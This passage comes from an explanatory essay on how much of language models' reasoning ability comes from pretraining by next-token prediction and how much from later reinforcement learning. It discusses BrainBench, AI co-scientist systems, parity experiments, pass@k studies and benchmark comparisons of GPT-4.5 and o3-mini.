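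The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences with the altered results, so they were using the rest of the summary and not just spotting clumsy edits. Swapping in sentences from other studies in the same area also lowered their scores a lot. But the opening sentences of a summary can reveal the result, because scientists write them after they know how the experiment came out and usually use them to introduce the ideas that the results will support. A test-taker who always expects the hypothesis in the first sentence to be confirmed would probably beat 50% without any knowledge of neuroscience. The human experts could use the same clue, so it doesn't explain why the models did better, but it does mean that the 81.4% score overstates how well the models can predict results in advance.

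BrainBench is the clearest case so far of prediction closing an information gap, and the models closed it mainly by drawing on more text than any person has time to read. They only had to choose between two outcomes. The scientists had already decided which experiment was worth doing, and that decision is most of the work in Swanson's kind of discovery.

### Connections that someone checked

Since 2025 some research groups have built systems that search the literature for such connections and have tested the systems' proposals. In February 2025 Google announced an "AI co-scientist", in which several copies of its Gemini 2.0 model generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how a family of small genetic elements spreads among many species of bacteria. Its top answer was that the elements use tails from different viruses that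 infect bacteria. Penadés's group had already established this in the laboratory but had not published it.

The confirmation in this case was unusually good because the group had done the experiments before it put the question to the system. But the answer was less novel than it first appeared. The material supplied to the system included the group's own 2023 paper on how these elements take tails from viruses, which left only a short step to the answer. Penadés had also chosen the problem.

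In May 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, described a closer match to Swanson's pattern. Its system, Robin, searched the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed treating it by helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. It then suggested ripasudil, a drug already prescribed for glaucoma in Japan. In Swanson's terms, the drug is A, clearing waste is B, and the disease is C. FutureHouse's scientists tested ripasudil on cells in the laboratory and found that it increased the clearing, which confirms the link from A to B. The tests don't show that patients would keep their sight, and the people who ran them also built Robin.

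Neither case shows what prediction alone can do, because both systems used commercial models that had substantial training after pretraining, along with search tools and instructions to look for new hypotheses. The systems supplied what Gwern thought was missing, a process that searches for connections, but a person chose the problems.

The small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that models rarely find such connections, because confirming one is slow. Two years passed between Swanson's first paper on fish oil and the report of the first trial, which had only 32 patients. Some other discoveries are faster to check. A programmer can often check a suspected security flaw in an afternoon by trying to exploit it, and a computer can check a formal proof. METR reports that the discovery of security flaws in software has accelerated sharply, and its count covers only public discoveries.

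## Separating what prediction taught from what later training added

Nearly all of today's best reasoning systems, including the models inside Google's co-scientist and Robin, were trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. If one of them solves a problem that nobody who wrote its training text could have solved, either stage could explain the success. Until someone separates the two contributions, the success isn't evidence for or against the view that predicting text teaches deep reasoning.

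Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model writes several complete solutions to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. Unlike pretraining, this does not require anyone to have written a solution down. A model could therefore surpass the people whose text it learned from, as AlphaZero surpassed human players, even if prediction alone could never have achieved that. When Sutskever said in 2023 that later training teaches a network how to behave but gives it no new knowledge, developers were not yet using this method on a large scale.

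### Copying authors who skip the working

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) uses a small task to show what prediction and later training each contribute. The task is to find the parity of a list of +1s and −1s. The parity is the product of the numbers, so it is −1 when the list contains an odd number of −1s. Some training texts give a long solution, which states the running product after each number, and the others give only the answer. For the list −1, +1, −1, −1, the long solution is −1, −1, +1, −1 and the short one is −1.

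Each step of a long solution is one easy multiplication. To learn from the short solutions, a network has to discover how to multiply the whole list at once. Even a shallow network could do this, but with 50 numbers it would need an unreasonable number of examples to learn how.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on mixtures of the two kinds of solution. At a temperature of 1, each model wrote long solutions about as often as they appeared in its training text, and those solutions were correct. The rest of the time it guessed, and half of its guesses were right. If *p* is the share of long solutions, the accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, or 62.5% when a quarter of the solutions are long.

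Near zero temperature, the same models did no better than chance unless long solutions made up more than about a third of the training text. The threshold follows from the first two tokens. A long solution always begins with the first number on the list. A short one begins with that number half the time, because to a model that can't work out the parity the answer is a coin toss. The first number is therefore always the most probable opening, with a probability of (1 + *p*)/2. Having written it, the model can carry on or stop, and the probabilities are

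$$P(\text{carry on}) = \frac{p}{(1+p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

Continuing is more probable than stopping only if 2*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* > 1/3. Below that, the model copies the first number, stops, and is right half the time. When the lists had 50 numbers and a quarter of the solutions were long, the models were still doing this after about ten million examples.

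A model that writes out the working as often as the human solutions do, a quarter of the time, does almost everything right by the standard of log loss, with a loss of about 1.56 bits per solution. A model that wrote out the working 99% of the time would answer nearly every question correctly, but its loss would be about 5.7 bits, because three quarters of the human solutions give only an answer. The chess models also had to depart from faithful prediction to play well. Lowering the temperature helped them because the most common move was usually sound, whereas the most common behaviour here is to skip the working.

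Rewarding correct answers changes the mixture. In the simplest version, the Self-Taught Reasoner method that came before Quiet-STaR, the model trains by next-token prediction on its own correct solutions. All the long solutions survive and half of the short ones do, so the share of long solutions rises from *p* to

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This doubles the odds of a long solution each round. A share of 25% becomes 40% after one round, which is over the threshold, and a share of 1% takes six rounds to pass it. Once the share is over the threshold, the model writes out the working every time near zero temperature and is always right. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified model, and the accuracy of their transformers (the type of network behind current language models) rose from chance to 100% soon after the switch to reinforcement learning.

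Prediction had taught the model every step of computing parity, and the rewards changed how often it used those steps. Someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that reinforcement learning had taught it parity. The result assumes that the training text already contains some correct long solutions, which Tsilivis and colleagues consider natural for text on the scale of the internet, and that the model has learned from them. In a similar experiment on multiplying two seven-digit numbers, where only 10% of the examples showed the working, the model did not learn the long solutions during pretraining in any of three attempts, so reinforcement learning had no such solutions to reinforce. With five-digit numbers and working shown in 25% of the examples, reinforcement learning raised accuracy near zero temperature from about 0 to about 100%.

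Results with real models were less clear. Tsilivis and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, further training on school arithmetic problems, only 5% of which showed the steps to the answer. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy to that of a copy trained with the steps for every problem. The model kept improving after that, and its solutions stopped resembling those in the further training. The researchers suspect it was by then drawing on its pretraining, but their experiment can't rule out that it was learning something new.

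### Giving the base model more attempts

If reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, the base model should be able to solve the same problems when it gets enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a chance *q* of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving it at least once is

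$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt, while the same model after further training always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 2% of the set and the trained model solves 60%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99%, and the trained model still solves 60%.

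Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models they were trained from overtook them within tens to hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the success rate at one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On a 2024 mathematics contest, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

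More attempts also mean more chances of a lucky guess. Answers in that contest, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. They found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 such school arithmetic problems that the base model had solved, and for five of the six contest problems they could judge.

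Later work mostly agrees when the problems are within the starting model's range. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong at first and right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, compares 20 publicly released models with the models they started from. The starting models already wrote long chains of thought, so the paper compares two amounts of later training and doesn't isolate pretraining. Yang divided each gain in single-attempt accuracy into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from reaching an answer before the length limit, and "reliability" is the gain from being right more often among finished answers. "Reach" is the gain from problems that the starting model finished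 and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss from the reverse case. Finishing made up about 82% of the change when the length limit was tight, and reliability made up most of the gain when there was enough room. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Yang's method treats a problem as out of a starting model's reach after only eight failed attempts, so it should, if anything, overstate how many new problems the trained models can solve. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% still counted as new after Yang sampled both models again or read the solutions. The main physics set included only problems that one starting model could sometimes solve, which limits how many new ones it could reveal, but a set without this filter gave similar results.

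In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original base model write the solutions again, inserting the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised it to 13.2%.

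So the base model could write 96% of the text in a much better set of solutions. The other 4% changed what followed, and the solutions became nearly twice as long. When the researchers instead inserted the base model's own most probable token at those places, after the same opening word, the base model scored only 14.7%. The trained model was evidently making choices that the base model did not favour. Sampling that favours whole solutions to which the base model assigns high probability, somewhat like lowering the temperature, raised scores by 2 to 4 points on an easier test but gave no consistent gain on AIME. On these problems, then, reinforcement learning adds more than the voting effect that improved the chess models.

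People often cite Yue and colleagues' result as an argument against reinforcement learning, but it is also evidence that prediction taught the models a good deal. If the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, then pretraining on text taught them to do the mathematics. This doesn't show that prediction took the models beyond the abilities of the people who wrote that text, because the problems were school and contest exercises that people can solve.

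It is also unclear what it means for a solution to be "in" a base model. A model trained on log loss gives every token some probability, so it gives every possible solution some probability too. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct answer. They claim that a few hundred to a thousand attempts are enough for a base model, and that claim has to be judged problem by problem.

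### Problems that the starting model never solves

The common training methods give a model nothing to learn from a problem it always gets wrong. They compare several attempts at the same problem, and if $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, the push towards or away from that attempt is proportional to

$$\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation (in practice with a tiny number added, to avoid dividing by zero). If every attempt fails, each $r_i$ equals the average and the push is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems from which a model would have to learn something new are exactly the ones that produce no signal.

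Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, avoided this problem by using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already had some training after pretraining, solved none of the puzzles in one family in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for every test that a program passed. After about 100 training steps this stopped helping, and they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for another 450 steps or so, then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved all the test puzzles in the family.

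This is the best evidence in the dispute that reinforcement learning can take a model past what it could do before. It is not quite conclusive, because 128 attempts are too few to detect a success rate of one in ten thousand. At 768 attempts per step, the model made roughly 350,000 attempts during the long plateau, so training may have amplified a rare success. But the partial credit had changed the model by then, and without partial credit the model didn't improve. On a different set of tasks, writing simulations of bouncing balls, the trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar features but did badly when a problem needed an unconventional approach. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics, where scores on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero after reinforcement learning.

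The most contested case is whether later training can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with made-up functions that transform strings of letters. A model first learned single functions by next-token prediction. It then learned to handle pairs it had never seen together, and chains of more than two, through reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another, but not through next-token training on the same data. This fits the experiments on invented people, in which pretrained models had learned separate facts but could not combine them. Yuan and colleagues report in a post about the work that reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them either. They argue that Yue and colleagues' finding holds only for tasks on which the starting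 model already does well.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a conflicting result. It trained a model on chains of three to five small algebra problems, where each problem depended on the answer to the one before. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal if the model had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples it didn't help at all, even though the model could solve each problem separately.

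*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results, based on what the model can do before reinforcement learning. If it can carry out each step when the steps are set separately, and it sometimes produces a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts, reinforcement learning strengthens these existing abilities. If it can do the steps but never puts them together, the outcome depends on whether a complete solution turns up during training. If it can't do the steps, it needs to learn them some other way first. In Qu's tests on three small models, those that could do every step reliably sometimes learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for them to start learning. The tests used artificial tasks, and it is much harder to identify the separate steps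 in real mathematics.

Amplification and new ability are hard to tell apart. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the complete solution about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, yet it can now solve problems it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument and counts the result as a new capability. That seems right when the question is about depth, because a long chain of inference is made of ordinary steps, and most people who fail at one do so by getting a step wrong.

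Another reply is that Yue and colleagues studied training runs that were too short. ProRL trains for much longer than usual, and its paper was one of the first to report success on puzzles that the starting model could hardly do. Yang analyzed its successor, ProRL v2, and found that its whole gain on physics problems came from finishing within the length limit. Most of its training didn't cover physics, though, so this doesn't contradict the puzzle result. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a short run mainly taught a model to format its answers as required. Training it for another 2,000 steps after it seemed to have stopped improving raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, with formatting errors set aside.

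The starting point may also matter more than the length of training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. Reinforcement learning on a copy saved after only 4 billion tokens raised the success rate on school arithmetic from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs on such early copies failed. The share of problems solved within 32 attempts also rose. That share fell only when the researchers first trained the model on one written solution per problem, as developers commonly do, before applying reinforcement learning. They conclude that the training on written solutions causes this narrowing.

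That can't be the whole explanation, because in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments reinforcement learning also followed directly on pretraining. Yue and colleagues also used larger models, which already did well on many of the problems, and allowed hundreds of attempts instead of 32. These differences could account for the disagreement. The number of attempts also matters in interpreting *KARL* (2026), which describes a system trained to search for documents. The trained system did better in two attempts than its starting model did in sixteen, but sixteen is well short of the number at which the base models usually overtook the trained ones.

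Solutions from a stronger model expand the set of problems a weaker model can solve more dependably than reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, clearly beat the base model at every number of attempts. Cai and colleagues used far fewer solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that a model needed slightly more than 32 attempts to solve and ten that it narrowly failed to solve in 256. They showed it a stronger model's solutions to these, then returned to reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, but fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. The choice of problems may have contributed to the difference.

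A model trained on another model's solutions is still learning to predict text. It gains the new ability from an author that could already solve the problems, which is how the breadth account says prediction works, but this doesn't explain how the stronger model got its ability. Text from such models is also easy to add to pretraining, so a recent base model may have learned some of its reasoning from solutions that reinforcement learning helped produce. In a comparison between that base model and its trained successor, this reasoning would count as a result of prediction.

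### More pretraining or more training to reason

Another way to separate the contributions is to compare a model that had much more pretraining with one that had much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI released one of each within a few weeks in early 2025. Its *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes the company as scaling two approaches. More unsupervised learning, which mainly means pretraining, is supposed to give a model a more accurate picture of the world and lead it to make fewer false statements. Training in chain-of-thought reasoning is supposed to let it solve complex problems in science and logic. GPT-4.5 came from the first approach and o3-mini from the second. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) says that GPT-4.5 works "without reasoning", and *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, from the deeplearning.ai newsletter, calls it the company's biggest model to date.

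The table compares both with GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model. The science and mathematics figures are OpenAI's, reproduced in Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released*. The figures for software and for SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, come from Data Phoenix's *OpenAI releases the long-awaited GPT-4.5* and DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5*, which give slightly different figures for GPT-4o. All figures are percentages.

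| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, answered correctly | about 38 | 62.5 | – |
| SimpleQA, answered falsely | about 60 | 37.1 | 80.3 |
| GPQA, specialist science questions | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 was far ahead on knowledge. o3-mini gave false answers to four out of five factual questions but still solved most of the contest problems, so a system can evidently reason well about mathematics with relatively little factual knowledge. Reinforcement learning probably did not cause o3-mini's poor recall, because o1, another OpenAI model trained to reason, gave false answers to 44% of the factual questions, not much worse than GPT-4.5. The more likely cause is o3-mini's size, which OpenAI has not published but which its name suggests is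 small.

GPT-4.5 solved about four times as many contest mathematics problems as GPT-4o, so scaling up pretraining improved more than recall. On GPQA, which requires both specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning, GPT-4.5 came within about 8 points of o3-mini. But it trailed o3-mini by 50 points on contest mathematics and improved much less over GPT-4o on software tasks, which suggests that more pretraining was a slow way to gain the abilities that reasoning training had already provided.

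The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o was not a controlled experiment, because the models differ in more than the amount of pretraining. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as a step forward in both pretraining and post-training. The companies that sell these systems also choose which scores to publish.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by applying the same reinforcement learning recipe to two base models from the Qwen3 family, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

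| Test | 4 billion, base | 8 billion, base | 4 billion, after RL | 8 billion, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (easier) | 71.1 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 26.3 |

Before any reinforcement learning, doubling the size of the base model roughly doubled its score on the contest problems. The smaller model overtook the larger one after reinforcement learning. The larger model gained only 5 to 7 points on the contests, about half the smaller model's gain, so the contributions of prediction and reinforcement learning overlap and can't be added up. Each contest has only 30 problems, and a second run of the smaller base model scored 12.5% on the 2024 problems instead of 10.0%, so differences of a few points mean little.

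Bansal and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning left scores on six tests outside mathematics essentially unchanged, whereas training on written solutions lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. Whatever their models knew about other subjects therefore came from pretraining. Quadrupling the number of parameters improved the base model on competition mathematics but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning. That gain became substantially larger when they added 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, to the original 50 billion used in pretraining, although the later training was the same.
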